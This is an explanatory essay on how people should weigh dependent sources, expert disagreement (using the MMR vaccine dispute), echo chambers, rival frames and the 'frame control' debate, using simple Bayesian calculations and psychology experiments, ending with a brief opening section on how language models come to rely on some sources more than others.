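Suppose the house is as likely to have damp as not, and builders report damp in 60% of damp houses and, by mistake, in 20% of dry ones. Each report of damp then has a likelihood ratio of 3. If all five builders inspect the house separately, the buyer can multiply the ratios, so the odds of damp are 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 243 to 1, a probability of 0.996. But if four of them never went inside and only repeated what the first one told them, they would have reported damp whether or not he was right. The odds are then 3 to 1, a probability of 0.75, the same as if she had asked one builder.

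Sources are dependent when one copies another or when a shared origin explains their agreement. Many are only partly dependent. Suppose each of the other four builders copies the first one half the time and otherwise inspects the house himself. When the first builder has correctly reported damp, the second will agree with a probability of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8. When the first has reported it by mistake, the second will still agree with a probability of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. The second report therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.8 / 0.6, or about 1.33, instead of 3. The same calculation for other rates of copying gives:

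| How often the other four copy | Odds of damp after five reports | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 243 to 1 | 0.996 |
| 20% of the time | 38 to 1 | 0.97 |
| Half the time | 9.5 to 1 | 0.90 |
| 90% of the time | 3.6 to 1 | 0.78 |
| Always | 3 to 1 | 0.75 |

Five builders who copy half the time are worth about as much as two who never copy.

Sources can also be dependent without any copying, for instance if all five builders use the same faulty damp meter. But agreement alone doesn't show dependence, since good builders will agree that a damp house is damp. To judge whether sources are dependent, we need to ask whether they would also agree if they were wrong.

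In 2018, Jeffrey Harvey and colleagues studied blogs that deny climate change. For their claims about polar bears, more than 80% of the blogs relied on the same source, a self-described expert who had done no research on the animals. Someone who read ten of these blogs would probably have found that the writers agreed, but gained little more evidence than from reading one.

### Whether people notice

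Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019), in *The Illusion of Consensus*, tested whether adults allow for this. Each of their experiments had 240 participants in three groups. One group read four articles in favour of a claim, each citing a different source, and one article against it. Another group read the same mix, but all four favourable articles cited the same source. The third group read only one article on each side. Participants rated their agreement with the claim from 0 to 100. The table shows how many points higher the average rating was in each of the first two groups than in the third.

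| What people read | Four different sources | One source cited four times |
|---|---|---|
| News articles about Japan's economy | +15 | +13 |
| Student essays about a tax in Sweden | +12 | +11 |
| News articles, with a question about the sources before the rating | +14 | +11 |
| News articles about a bear at a school | +23 | +4 |

In the first three experiments, one expert cited four times was about as convincing as four experts. Participants were good at picking out the sources they had seen, so they had not simply overlooked the names. In a further experiment, the researchers first asked people whether articles with different sources or articles with the same source were more believable. Half chose different sources, a third saw no difference and 16% chose the same source. Even those who chose different sources later rated the two kinds similarly, 20 and 14 points above the study's third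 group. However, each group contained only about 40 such people, so the study could easily have missed a real difference of 6 points.

The bear claim is the exception. If only one student saw the bear, three more articles about that student add almost no evidence, and people's ratings of the claim reflected this.

Other experiments have also found that people can allow for dependence between sources. People give less weight to a majority whose members all rely on the same hearsay, all saw the same event or all have the same motive, but they do not discount one whose members merely think alike. *How wise is the crowd* (Pfänder, De Courson and Mercier, 2025) reports six experiments with 1,197 people in Britain. Participants took agreement as a sign that informants were accurate and competent, but less so when the informants shared a bias.

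The number of reports matters too. In *Limits of repetition in the illusion of consensus* (2025), Connor Desai, Ransom and colleagues showed people up to ten invented social media posts in favour of genetically modified crops. Each post cited a new expert for one group and the same expert for the other. The two groups were about equally persuaded after four posts, but after that confidence kept rising in the group that saw new experts and levelled off in the other. A second experiment, with posts against the crops, found the same pattern. Both experiments excluded people who misremembered the experts' names, so the results apply only to people who noticed the repetition. They also covered only one topic.

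### Why the results differ

People vary widely in whether they find several sources more persuasive than one. In *Sensitivity to Online Consensus Effects Within Individuals and Claim Types* (Alister, Ransom and colleagues, 2024), 75 people each judged 60 claims after reading four posts about each. Nearly everybody moved towards the majority when the posts agreed. On average, posts with different sources moved people only 2 points further than posts that shared a source. But 22% of participants were clearly more persuaded by different sources, typically by 9 points, and 8% were more persuaded by a shared source, also by 9 points. The rest showed no clear preference. *How Convincing Is a Crowd?* (Alister and colleagues, 2025) also reports that most people were insensitive to whether sources were independent.

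The 8% may have had a reason, since four journalists who quote the same economist may each have chosen her as the best person to quote. Yousif and colleagues used student essays to make this less likely, though they accept that the students might still have picked the most persuasive source.

UNSW's *How can we get better at telling misinformation from reliable expert consensus?* (2022) describes research on another possibility, that people think different experts share data or methods. Four economists who used the same figures would not be four independent sources. When researchers made the independence of the sources clearer, people gave it more weight. The assumption of shared data or methods explains why four economists were no more convincing than one economist cited four times, but not why citing her four times was more convincing than citing her once. For that, people must either take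 repetition as a sign of quality or be swayed by the repetition itself. There is some evidence that repetition itself sways people. Ransom, Perfors and Stephens (2021), in *Social meta-inference and the evidentiary value of consensus*, found that the number of posts had more effect on people's beliefs than the number of people who wrote them.

Yousif and colleagues suggest that people discount repetition in cases like the bear story, where anyone present could have seen the truth for themselves. But Alister and colleagues compared claims of this kind with economic forecasts and matters of taste, and found that the independence of sources had much the same effect on all three. Perhaps the bear story made it more obvious that the extra articles added nothing. This is usually less obvious in everyday life, because people seldom mention where they got their opinions.

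### Choosing between two experts

Dependence also matters when experts disagree and a listener counts how many are on each side. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice can reasonably choose between two experts without becoming an expert. By a novice he means someone with no opinions on the subject, or none that they trust enough to use. The philosopher John Hardwig had argued that a novice's trust must be blind, because the novice lacks the expert's reasons. Goldman replies that a novice may still have reasons to think one expert's reasons are better than the other's. He considers five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials, interests and track records.

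The dispute over the MMR vaccine is a useful test because its outcome is now clear. In 1998 Andrew Wakefield, a doctor at the Royal Free Hospital in London, and 12 colleagues published a paper in *The Lancet*, a leading medical journal, about 12 children with bowel problems and developmental disorders. In eight cases, a parent or doctor had linked the child's behavioural problems to the vaccine, which protects against measles, mumps and rubella. The researchers wrote that they had not proved a link, but Wakefield told journalists that he favoured separate vaccines for the three diseases. Most specialists said that MMR was safe, and many parents of one-year-olds had to decide whom to believe.

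Goldman thinks novices can rarely judge an expert's arguments directly, because they can't check the technical claims or how well those claims support the conclusion. They can sometimes judge indirectly. If one expert answers every objection and the other doesn't, the first probably knows more. Quick, smooth answers are weaker evidence, since a coached witness can give them too. Comparing answers would not have helped most parents much in the dispute over MMR and autism, because both sides had answers to each other. But parents could follow some of the arguments without medical training. The paper that suggested a link studied only twelve children and had no comparison group of healthy children. Children also have their first MMR dose at about the age when parents begin to notice autism, so some cases would follow the vaccine by chance.

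Other experts' agreement was evidence in favour of the vaccine from the start, but it was hard to say how strong that evidence was. Many family doctors were presumably repeating official advice, so a parent who asked three of them might have learned little more than by asking one. Later research was more independent. In 2002 Danish researchers studied more than 537,000 children and found that those who had received the vaccine were no more likely to have an autism diagnosis than those who had not. They used their own country's records, so they could have found a link if there had been one.

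In 1998, people could not use credentials to choose between the two sides, since Wakefield was a qualified doctor at a well-known hospital. Goldman treats credentials as another form of agreement, because an institution awards them to people who have mastered the methods and facts it considers basic.

A parent who compared known interests in 1998 would have leaned towards the wrong side. Parents could easily see that vaccine manufacturers had money at stake and that the government wanted high vaccination rates. The journalist Brian Deer only reported in 2004 that Wakefield had received money through lawyers who hoped to sue the manufacturers.

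An expert's interests can still be useful evidence of bias. Goldman cites a 1999 analysis of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of studies sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The gap might arise partly because companies choose promising drugs to study. Novices find it harder to detect a bias that a whole field shares, because everyone they could ask may have it.

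Goldman has most hope for track records. Novices can sometimes judge whether an expert's past answers were right, because a claim that is out of their reach at one time can be easy to check later. His example is a prediction that there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. Hardly anyone can check it today, but anyone in Santa Fe will be able to on that day. Likewise, a car owner who can't follow a mechanic's diagnosis can tell whether the car now starts. Some successes are also very unlikely to be luck, such as landing a spacecraft on the moon. Once novices have identified a few real experts this way, they can give some trust to the people those experts train or recommend.

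Neither side in the MMR dispute had a track record that parents could easily look up, but the claim that the vaccine caused autism could be tested. If it caused a large share of cases, diagnoses should fall where doctors stopped using it. Japan stopped using MMR in 1993, and a 2005 study of one district of Yokohama found that diagnoses had kept rising. Parents can understand this result without knowing immunology, though they still have to trust the researchers who counted the cases.

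By 2005 a novice had good reasons to side with defenders of the MMR vaccine. In 1998 the best evidence available was that most experts supported the vaccine and that the study questioning it was weak, with only 12 children. This was enough to favour vaccination, but a parent had to know how much to discount doctors who were repeating each other.

### Whether followers count

Goldman's argument about numbers uses the same reasoning as the builders. Suppose a guru believes some claim, and a follower believes whatever the guru does. The follower's agreement has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it adds nothing to the guru's word. The same is true of a follower who adopts only 80% of the guru's opinions, if he is just as likely to adopt a false one as a true one, because the ratio is 0.8 / 0.8, which is still 1. His agreement counts only if he is more likely to agree when the guru is right, for example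 because he has evidence of his own, or because he examines the guru's reasons and is ready to reject them.

Goldman concludes that a smaller group of more reliable and more independent experts can outweigh a larger one. He writes that he would not tell a novice to side with creationists even if they outnumbered evolutionary scientists, because he thinks creationists depend more on their leaders. But he assumes that the novice knows about as much as most philosophers do about how each side forms its beliefs, which makes the choice much easier.

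The philosopher John Pollock suggested that a novice who knows of no connection between two experts may treat them as independent. Goldman answered that experts in the same field have very often learned from the same people, so independence is a poor default assumption.

The philosophers David Coady and Jennifer Lackey, among others, have also challenged the argument. An obvious objection is that followers choose whom to follow. If a thousand people follow a guru because her predictions kept coming true, the size of the crowd is evidence that she is reliable. This seems right, but it supports Goldman's main point as much as it weakens it. Like other kinds of prestige, the crowd gives a novice reason to trust the guru more. But a novice who already knows her record gains nothing from the followers. Their agreement on a new question also doesn't count as a thousand further opinions, since none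 of them has looked into it.

A more general objection is that experts may not deserve novices' trust. Mizrahi's *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias* cites evidence that experts have much the same cognitive biases as novices, and that their judgments under uncertainty are not significantly more accurate. Goldman can partly accept this, because he distinguishes reputed experts from real ones. A track record would show the difference, and would also show that expertise varies by task, since a doctor who is poor at forecasting may be very good at setting bones.

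Guerrero, in *Living with Ignorance*, asks what a novice should do if all the experts may be biased, or if nobody can tell which ones are. He suspects this is the usual situation. Parents in 1998 were in something close to it, and comparing the experts' interests did not help them. In such cases, Goldman's method is only as good as the other evidence available. Goldman admits that a juror in a civil trial can't look up the expert witnesses' records.

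### Fields without checkable results

Track records are no help if a novice can never tell whether an expert was right. In *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, Nguyen calls a field a cognitive island if outsiders cannot judge its results and it has no links to another field whose results they can judge.

Number theory and particle physics meet the first condition, since most people can't tell a good proof from nonsense. But nuclear engineers rely on particle physics, and anyone can see that reactors produce electricity. An outsider can trust the engineers because the reactors work, and the physicists because the engineers trust them. Morality and art criticism seem to lack such links. Someone with bad moral judgment won't recognise good moral advice, and no technology that outsiders can check depends on the opinions of jazz critics. Nguyen thinks philosophy and macroeconomics might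 also meet both conditions.

The philosopher Michael Cholbi concluded that moral advice is useless, because only people who lack moral expertise need it and they can't recognise a good adviser. Nguyen replies that almost nobody is a complete novice. Someone who is sensible in general but often gives offence when joking about race can look for a friend who is sensible about everything else and trust that friend about such jokes too. People can also reasonably think that a friend has better moral judgement than they do if the friend keeps raising arguments they had not thought of and they usually end up agreeing.

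This reply works for people who start with fairly good judgment. A racist using the same method will choose worse racists as advisers, and they will seem insightful to him. Nothing outside the field will correct him, so his mistakes can grow into what Nguyen calls a runaway echo chamber, even if he is neither lazy nor dishonest. Nguyen also sees no way to create a credential that everybody would accept. Libertarians and progressives may agree on who counts as an economist but will disagree about which economists are best.

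Few fields are likely to be complete islands. Nguyen allows for degrees, and suggests the term "cognitive swamp" for a field that is merely hard to check. High finance before the mortgage crash might be an example, because outsiders took years to find out that something was wrong. Many frames are partly islands, because they combine claims that outsiders can check with values that outsiders can't.

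### Institutions that check sources

Most people rely on institutions such as medical regulators, universities and scientific journals to vet experts for them, so a novice needs to judge only the institution. Nguyen, for example, can't assess an aeronautical engineer's work, but he trusts the profession's licences because planes rarely crash.

Wakefield's paper passed peer review, in which other specialists assess a paper before a journal publishes it. Reviewers usually see only the manuscript, not the patients or the original records, so they can criticise a weak design but will often miss false data. In 2004, after Deer's reporting, ten of Wakefield's co-authors withdrew the suggestion that the vaccine might be to blame. *The Lancet* retracted the paper in February 2010, and in May the General Medical Council, which licenses British doctors, struck Wakefield off. The institutions took 12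 years to correct the mistake, with a newspaper's help, and vaccination rates in Britain fell in the meantime.

A licence shows that someone once met a standard, but it doesn't show that their latest claim is true. The standard may also be poor evidence of skill. Goldman cites the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who argued that the real expertise of mental health professionals was very much in doubt, although their profession values credentials highly.

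Courts face Goldman's problem whenever two expert witnesses disagree. From 1923, American federal courts asked whether the principle behind scientific testimony had gained general acceptance in its field. In 1993 the Supreme Court made general acceptance one of several criteria, along with others such as peer review. A judge who applies either of these two criteria is relying on other experts, so the criteria work only as well as those experts do.

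Institutions can also make one judgment look like several. The philosopher Elijah Millgram observes that university departments often count a candidate's peer-reviewed publications instead of reading them. Suppose two reviewers like a paper, the journal publishes it, a university hires its author partly for that reason, and a newspaper quotes the author as a professor. A reader may think the journal, the university and the newspaper have each vouched for the author separately, when most of the evidence is the opinion of two reviewers.

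Experts' shared mistakes matter most in fields that outsiders can't check, unlike engineering, where a crash would eventually expose them. Reviewers and examiners learned the subject from the generation before them, and they approve candidates who have mastered what they consider basic. If the basics are sound, this keeps out frauds and beginners. If the basics are mistaken, strict examiners will pass the mistake on more reliably than lax ones.

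## Judging a frame rather than a claim

A buyer can test a wall for damp with a meter, and she and the builder will agree on what the reading means. A frame is harder to test because it includes ideas about what counts as evidence, which questions matter and who is worth listening to. People tend to approve of a frame when they judge it by its own ideas and to reject it when they judge it by a rival's. Similarly, examiners seldom notice a mistake they pass on, because they learned it together with the standards they examine by.

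*Narrative and the Rationality of Traditions* (Lutz, 2019) explains the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre's view that people learn to reason within traditions, each with its own standards of justice and rationality, and that nobody can compare these traditions from a neutral position outside them all. *More about MacIntyre* (2006) mentions his example of someone in Ireland in 1700 who could live among both the native Irish and the English plantation owners. The Irish called one town Doire Colmcille, after the oak grove of St Columba, and the English called it Londonderry, after the London companies that had settled there. This person could hardly ask the way there without accepting one side's account of whose town it was.

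MacIntyre thought that all traditions describe the same real world and can fail to make sense of it, so he did not conclude that they are all equally good.

### Belief and trust move together

The difficulty already appears when one person makes one claim. Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020), in *Formal models of source reliability*, give the example of Anna, who believes that vaccines don't cause autism and sees a distant acquaintance say online that they do. This single message bears on both the claim and the acquaintance, and she is certain of neither. The simplest model of what she should do comes from the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann. It makes three assumptions:

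- A reliable speaker always tells the truth.
- An unreliable speaker takes no notice of the truth and asserts the claim with probability *a*, which is normally 0.5.
- Whether the speaker is reliable has nothing to do with whether the claim is true.

Let *h* be the probability that the hearer gives the claim beforehand, and *r* the probability that the speaker is reliable. The speaker might assert the claim because they are reliable and it is true, which has probability *hr*. Or they might be unreliable and assert it anyway, which has probability *a*(1 − *r*). Once the hearer has heard the claim, their trust in the speaker should equal the reliable speaker's share of the total:

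new trust = *hr* / (*hr* + *a*(1 − *r*))

The claim is true whenever a reliable speaker asserts it, and a fraction *h* of the time when an unreliable one does, so

new belief = (*hr* + *ha*(1 − *r*)) / (*hr* + *a*(1 − *r*))

Suppose two people hear the same speaker make the same claim, and both start with 0.7 trust in the speaker:

| | Hearer who gives the claim 0.1 | Hearer who gives the claim 0.9 |
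|---|---|---|
| Speaker is reliable and the claim is true | 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07 | 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 |
| Speaker is unreliable and asserts it anyway | 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 | 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 |
| Trust afterwards | 0.07 / 0.22 = 0.32 | 0.63 / 0.78 = 0.81 |
| Belief afterwards | 0.39 | 0.98 |

Both hearers now believe the claim more, but one of them trusts the speaker less than half as much as before. The likelihood ratio of the report, as evidence that the speaker is reliable, is *h* / *a*, so trust rises if the hearer already thought the claim more likely than *a* and falls if they thought it less likely. If the speaker makes two more unrelated claims, and one hearer again gives each a probability of 0.1 and the other 0.9, their trust ends up at about 0.02 and 0.93 respectively.

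A frame supplies many of these starting probabilities, so two people with different frames can come to trust different speakers even when both reason correctly from where they started.

People are often right to trust a source less when it makes a claim they find improbable. A physicist who reads on a blog that particles at CERN have travelled faster than light should think less of the blog, because her doubt rests on a century of experiments that she could cite to anyone. People have less reason to do this when the claim seems improbable because of the frame in dispute. Suppose a judge thinks that regulation does more harm than good, and an expert testifies that a safety rule saved lives. If the judge has looked into many similar rules and found that they failed, he has grounds for doubting the expert. If his doubt comes only from his general outlook, he is using that outlook to discredit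 evidence against it.

Hearers can also lower their trust several times for a single disagreement. The fall to 0.02 depended on the three claims being unconnected, but claims from the same frame tend to be true or false together, so 0.02 is far too low. Suppose the hearer gives a probability of 0.1 to all three being true and 0.9 to all three being false. If unreliable speakers toss a coin for each claim, they will assert all three only one time in eight, and trust falls only from 0.70 to 0.65. But people with a mistaken frame would probably make all three claims with equal confidence. The three claims then count as one, and trust falls to 0.32.

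Erik Olsson's rival model also allows for speakers who are wrong more often than they are right. Suppose a hearer thinks a speaker's reliability is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and gives a claim a probability of 0.1. When the speaker makes the claim, the hearer's belief stays at 0.1, but the speaker's expected reliability falls from 0.5 to 0.37. If the speaker repeats the claim, the hearer's belief falls to 0.06. A distrusted speaker can therefore persuade people of the opposite, which can't happen in Bovens and Hartmann's model, where hearing a claim never makes it less credible.

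Merdes and colleagues report evidence that people update belief and trust together in simple experimental scenarios. They also simulated both models and concluded that neither solves the basic problem that hearers need initial estimates of both the claim and the speaker before they can improve either.

A sceptic can come to believe an unlikely claim if several people make it independently. Bovens and Hartmann (2003), in *Testimony*, discuss the "too odd not to be true" effect, in which a less plausible report from independent witnesses can be more credible than a more plausible one. Suppose two witnesses each have a 0.3 chance of being reliable, and unreliable witnesses pick a suspect at random. If both name the same person out of two equally likely suspects, the probability that they are right is 0.78. If they name the same person out of a hundred, it is 0.95, because two people who are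 guessing would rarely agree. So a hearer who dismissed one outsider's strange report has reason to reconsider when a second, unconnected outsider reports the same thing.

### Scoring predictions

People find it harder to mark their own frame generously if they have made predictions that anyone can check. Richard Ngo borrows a method for this from Garrabrant induction, a mathematical theory that treats models as traders on a prediction market. Traders buy and sell shares that pay 1 if some event happens, so a price of 0.5 implies a probability of 0.5.

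In a simple version, a trader whose own forecast is 0.8 when the market price is 0.5 puts 80% of its stake on the event happening and 20% on it not happening. If the event happens, the stake grows by a factor of 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6. If not, it shrinks by a factor of 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4. After ten such questions, a trader that was right eight times has nearly seven times its original stake, and one that was right five times has about a tenth. If the market price was already 0.8, the stake stays the same whatever happens, so a frame earns nothing from predictions that everyone else would also make. Ngo suggests treating a trader's wealth as a measure of how true a frame is compared with the others in the market.

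This works where frames make predictions about the same things. Ngo illustrates the difficulty with a climate change debate between an economist and an environmentalist. The economist may be much better at forecasting the effects of particular policies. The environmentalist makes a few large predictions, such as that the proposed measures won't keep carbon dioxide below 450 parts per million, and considers most of the economist's figures irrelevant. If they both forecast only two or three of the same things, the score will be weak evidence about either frame.

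In 1980 the economist Julian Simon and the biologist Paul Ehrlich bet on whether five metals would cost more in ten years, after inflation. The prices fell and Ehrlich paid. In 1995 Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider offered Simon another bet, on fifteen trends that included global temperature. Simon refused because he thought the trends did not measure human welfare directly. Simon and Ehrlich disagreed partly about what would happen and partly about which events mattered, and no bet could settle the second part.

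Ngo tentatively proposes that frames should gain influence through their predictions and decisions, and that this influence should then be used to choose the values for judging later decisions. But an economist's accurate forecasts of fuel prices don't show how much a coral reef is worth. One commenter on *Tabooing "Frame Control"* objected that insisting on questions people can bet on may itself impose a frame. This seems right when someone treats whatever people can't bet on as unimportant, but it isn't a reason to ignore bets where they are possible.

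### Checking on shared ground and trying a frame on

People who disagree about a frame can still test each other on subjects where both know the answers. Bovens and Hartmann, in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, study calibration as one way to get better evidence from a possibly faulty instrument. For example, someone who doubts a thermometer can first test it in melting ice. In their model of speakers, a claim that the hearer knows to be true has *h* = 1, so each such claim doubles the odds that the speaker is reliable. Three of them would raise the sceptical hearer's trust from 0.32 to 0.79. One false claim would reduce it to zero because the model's reliable speakers never make mistakes, which is too harsh a rule for real people.

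These tests resemble Goldman's use of track records to choose between experts, and they work best when they cover topics close to the one in dispute. If an environmentalist correctly explains how a carbon tax works, an economist has reason to listen to her about climate policy, but less reason to adopt her view of what people owe to future generations.

People can also adopt a frame temporarily. Camp observes that they do this when they read fiction, and sometimes in political or personal arguments, where they may come to see a subject as the other person does "from the inside". What they notice this way is more useful if they can confirm it afterwards without the frame. Suppose the house buyer spends an afternoon looking at houses as a builder would, and notices that the doors stick on one side of the hall. She can check the floor with a spirit level and show the result to somebody who has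 never thought about subsidence.

When someone tries out a frame, her standards may shift during the trial, so that the frame seems to succeed because she now judges by it. It would help to decide beforehand what she expects to learn and when she will stop. She could also ask somebody who did not take part whether her judgment has improved.

### MacIntyre's test

MacIntyre's way of comparing frames does not need a shared list of questions. It starts from what he called an epistemological crisis, in which the account that a person or tradition relied on no longer makes sense of their experience. A trusted friend turns out to have been lying, for instance, or a theory keeps failing in ways that its supporters can't repair. Lutz sets out MacIntyre's three requirements for resolving a crisis:

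1. The new account solves the problems that caused the crisis.
2. It explains why the old account was open to that kind of failure.
3. It shows how the solution and the explanation fit into the larger story of the tradition.

In *Whose Justice? Which Rationality?* (1988), MacIntyre argued that people in a failing tradition can find a rival tradition's explanation of the failure convincing by the standards they already hold. They then have a reason to change their minds even before they accept the rival's standards.

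In physics, for example, nineteenth-century astronomers found that Mercury's orbit was slowly turning faster than Newton's theory predicted. Later measurements put the difference at 43 seconds of arc per century. Some astronomers searched for an unseen planet that might be pulling on Mercury, but nobody found one. Einstein's general theory of relativity accounts for the 43 seconds. It also explains why Newton's theory works so well elsewhere, since the two theories give almost the same results where gravity is weak and objects move slowly. A Newtonian could accept this as a success because Newtonians had made the measurements and recognised the problem themselves.

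The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alasdair Chalmers MacIntyre* connects the test to the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos, who thought that a better theory accounts for both the promise and the failure of the one it replaces. Thomas Kuhn had compared a change of paradigm to a religious conversion. MacIntyre objected that this treats a scientific revolution as if scientists had to question everything at once. On his account, Galileo made progress by struggling with and reinterpreting problems that medieval astronomers and physicists already recognised.

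The rival must be able to accept the explanation, because it is easy to explain a rival away. A Marxist can say that economists serve the rich, and an economist can say that Marxists envy them, but neither explanation will convince the other side by its own standards. The environmentalist can do better by arguing that the price of petrol leaves out externalities such as pollution, so that by economists' own theory people will burn too much of it. To reply in the same way, the economist would have to explain why Ehrlich's forecast about metals failed, using facts about mining and substitution that an ecologist would accept.

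The test still has limits. It works only on people who admit something has failed, and a frame that makes few definite claims may never face a crisis. It also needs somebody who understands both traditions well, like the person in Ireland. And the story of a failure depends partly on who tells it. MacIntyre came to defend the tradition of Thomas Aquinas. In his history of Catholic philosophy, the tradition declined when the followers of Duns Scotus and William of Ockham displaced Aquinas in the universities. Those followers thought they were improving it, and could have described the same years as a recovery from Aquinas's mistakes.

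MacIntyre also warned against too much confidence in whichever account comes next. Jane Austen's Emma misjudges nearly everybody, then learns the truth with Mr Knightley's help and settles into it happily, while Hamlet never reaches an interpretation he can be sure of. MacIntyre complained that philosophers had usually been like Emma. Someone who has just abandoned a frame has learned that a frame can seem obviously right and still be wrong, which is a reason to be cautious about the new one too.

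### Echo chambers

All of these tests depend on outsiders being heard. Nguyen's *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles* distinguishes two ways this can fail. In an epistemic bubble, people have not come across the other side. His example is a circle of reliable professors of aesthetics who would keep each other well informed about opera and ballet but might miss the news that their country was sliding into fascism. Someone can burst the bubble by telling them what they missed.

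Members of an echo chamber may hear outsiders but have learned to distrust them. Nguyen defines an echo chamber as a community with a large gap in trust between members and non-members. Members create the gap by discrediting outsiders and building up one another's authority. To belong, a person has to share some core beliefs, including those that justify the gap. Nguyen draws on a study by Kathleen Hall Jamieson and Joseph Cappella of the American radio host Rush Limbaugh and other conservative media. Limbaugh attacked the mainstream press as a whole, gave familiar words new meanings, and explained opposing views in ways that also undermined the character of the people who held them.

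Updating belief and trust together does the most harm in an echo chamber. Followers start with little trust in an outsider and think the outsider's claim is improbable, so hearing it lowers their trust further. The leader can even gain trust by predicting the criticism. Suppose a follower who trusts a leader at 0.7 hears him warn that the newspapers will attack him, and then they do. If the follower thinks the attack was certain if the leader is honest but only half as likely if he isn't, the likelihood ratio is 2 and trust rises to 0.82. The follower's estimates are mistaken, because newspapers would be at least as likely to attack a leader who was lying, so the attack is no evidence of his honesty. In this way, exposure to outside views can strengthen an echo chamber, even though it would burst a bubble.

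People can also weaken their evidence without a leader's help. In another of Nguyen's examples, someone who believes in the Paleo diet gathers advisers and trusts them because they believe in it too. Even if each adviser reached that view independently, their agreement is weak evidence for the diet, because anyone who disagreed would have been left out.

Somebody who carefully checks claims with the people they trust most may only go further astray, as in a runaway echo chamber. Nguyen suggests that escaping one may take a radical "rebooting" of beliefs, in which a person stops relying on their old judgments of whom to trust and starts again.

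MacIntyre would probably have doubted this remedy, since he thought Descartes's attempt to doubt everything at once invited mental breakdown. The case Nguyen discusses suggests a more gradual way out. Derek Black grew up expected to become a leader of American white nationalism, but left the movement after a Jewish fellow student began inviting Black to Friday night dinners. The invitations gave Black a reason to trust one outsider's goodwill, and the arguments could follow. One case can't show how often this works, and few people would go to such trouble for someone with those views.

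### Frames that feel right

People can also mistake the feeling that a frame fits for evidence that it is true, even without pressure from a group. A false frame can "click" just as a true one can. Camp uses caricature to show how easily this feeling arises. A cartoonist who exaggerates Barack Obama's ears makes them seem to belong with a bookish, Spock-like character, and people sometimes invent causes to justify such a connection. When a frame seems to make sense of everything, people can also overlook known facts that fit it badly and become less likely to look for new ones.

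Frames can influence even people who reject them. Camp's examples include stereotypes, slurs and insinuations. The same gesture can look threatening or merely awkward depending on what the observer associates with the person's race. Checking whether a statement is true does not protect against this influence, because the statement may well be true. Someone who mentions for effect that Obama's middle name is Hussein has said nothing false, and can deny having meant anything by it.

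A listener can ask what a detail is supposed to explain. Obama's middle name explains nothing about his policies, so it should not be central to anyone's picture of him. But asking may not remove the impression, because people only partly control what they notice. So the fact that a frame holds someone's attention is poor evidence that they believe it, and even poorer evidence that they should.

### The dispute over "frame control"

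Some people exploit these weaknesses in those closest to them. Aella's 2021 essay *Frame Control* describes how her father ordered her to end all contact with her best friend. She was angry, but within his frame her anger was a sign of sin, so she felt guilty and tried to be grateful for his efforts as a parent. She uses "frame control" for cases like this, in which someone ends up inside another person's frame without noticing or agreeing to it. Open persuasion doesn't count, because the listener can see it.

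Aella tells readers to ignore intent when they look for frame control. She once spent time with a cult whose members excused the harm their leader did because he meant well, and she thinks many people who do such harm sincerely believe they mean well. Her response is to "burn it with fire", shutting them out of her life without trying to understand them. She admits that this is dangerous advice, that everybody does some of the things she describes, and that people will use the label to attack others. She distinguishes the harmful cases by how often and how intensely the behavior occurs, whether it makes people distrust their own minds, and whether threats to their income or friendships back it up.

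Raemon, a moderator of the forum LessWrong, replied in 2023 with *Tabooing "Frame Control"*, which tries to replace the phrase with more exact ones. Raemon distinguishes between holding a frame at all, presenting it strongly, insisting on it after others have tried to use a different one, manipulating people into it and threatening them if they refuse. His examples combine these in different ways:

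| Person | Presents the frame strongly | Insists on it | Manipulates |
|---|---|---|---|
| A colleague who sees every problem as a case for libertarianism | Yes | Somewhat | No |
| A mother-in-law who keeps asking about grandchildren | No | Yes | Not very much |
| A boss with a clear vision for the company | Yes | Yes | No more than most people |
| A guru with an answer to everything | Yes | Yes | Yes |

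A boss may change how employees think for years after they leave the job, and Raemon suggests that employees are paid partly to accept some of this. He also describes a depressed friend whose helpers gradually come to see the world in the same distorted way. The friend has no power over them and may intend no harm, so Raemon doesn't think frame control requires a strong personality.

Critics argued that the concept covers far too much. One of Aella's warning signs was that a person doesn't laugh nervously or show any willingness to adopt other people's opinions. Several readers replied that this describes anyone who yields to evidence but not to social pressure, and that such disagreeable people are the best protection against a guru. One reader complained that the essay did not separate its claims well enough for anyone to check them. Aella agreed that a more concrete version would be better,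 but said she could either write vaguely about something elusive or not write about it.

The broadest objection is that nearly all communication tries to change what is in someone else's mind, so opposing all frame control would mean opposing conversation. One commenter on Raemon's post disliked confident claims about what other people think or feel, and another answered that accusations of frame control seem to be such claims themselves. The first replied that describing what someone has visibly done is less manipulative than making claims about their mind that nobody can check.

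Raemon's list is more useful than the single label because it lets people disagree about one thing at a time. But it leaves out the worst part of Aella's childhood, which was that her objections counted as evidence against her. The same comments describe a similar practice in the NXIVM cult, called the "NXIVM flip". When a member complained, the leaders said the complaint revealed a flaw in the member. Members who accept this will think a complaint is equally likely whether the leaders are good or bad. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so no number of complaints can change their opinion of the leaders.

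This test is narrower than Aella's and easier to apply. She ends by advising people to pay careful attention to how they feel, which may help someone who is uneasy and can't yet say why. But her father's frame had changed what her own anger meant to her, so feelings are not an independent check. People outside the relationship are a better check, and a guru who persuades followers to drop their old friends removes it.

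Another commenter suggested a university course in mechanics as a useful comparison. The lecturer presents one frame, leaves out what spirits or other people's feelings might have to do with motion, and gives better marks to students who use that frame well. None of this is sinister. Students who ask about air resistance will get an answer to their question, and they can drop the course without losing their friends.

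## How language models learn from human writing and weigh its sources

Richard Ngo remarks that cultural learning is fairly similar to the way developers train the most advanced neural networks, which learn mainly from data produced by people or other networks. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are an example. Researchers can control what a model reads and ask it the same question thousands of times, which they can't do with people. This makes models convenient for studying how a learner comes to rely on some sources more than others. Researchers usually say that a model trusts a source when its answers move towards the source's claims. This usage leaves open whether the model has anything like human trust.

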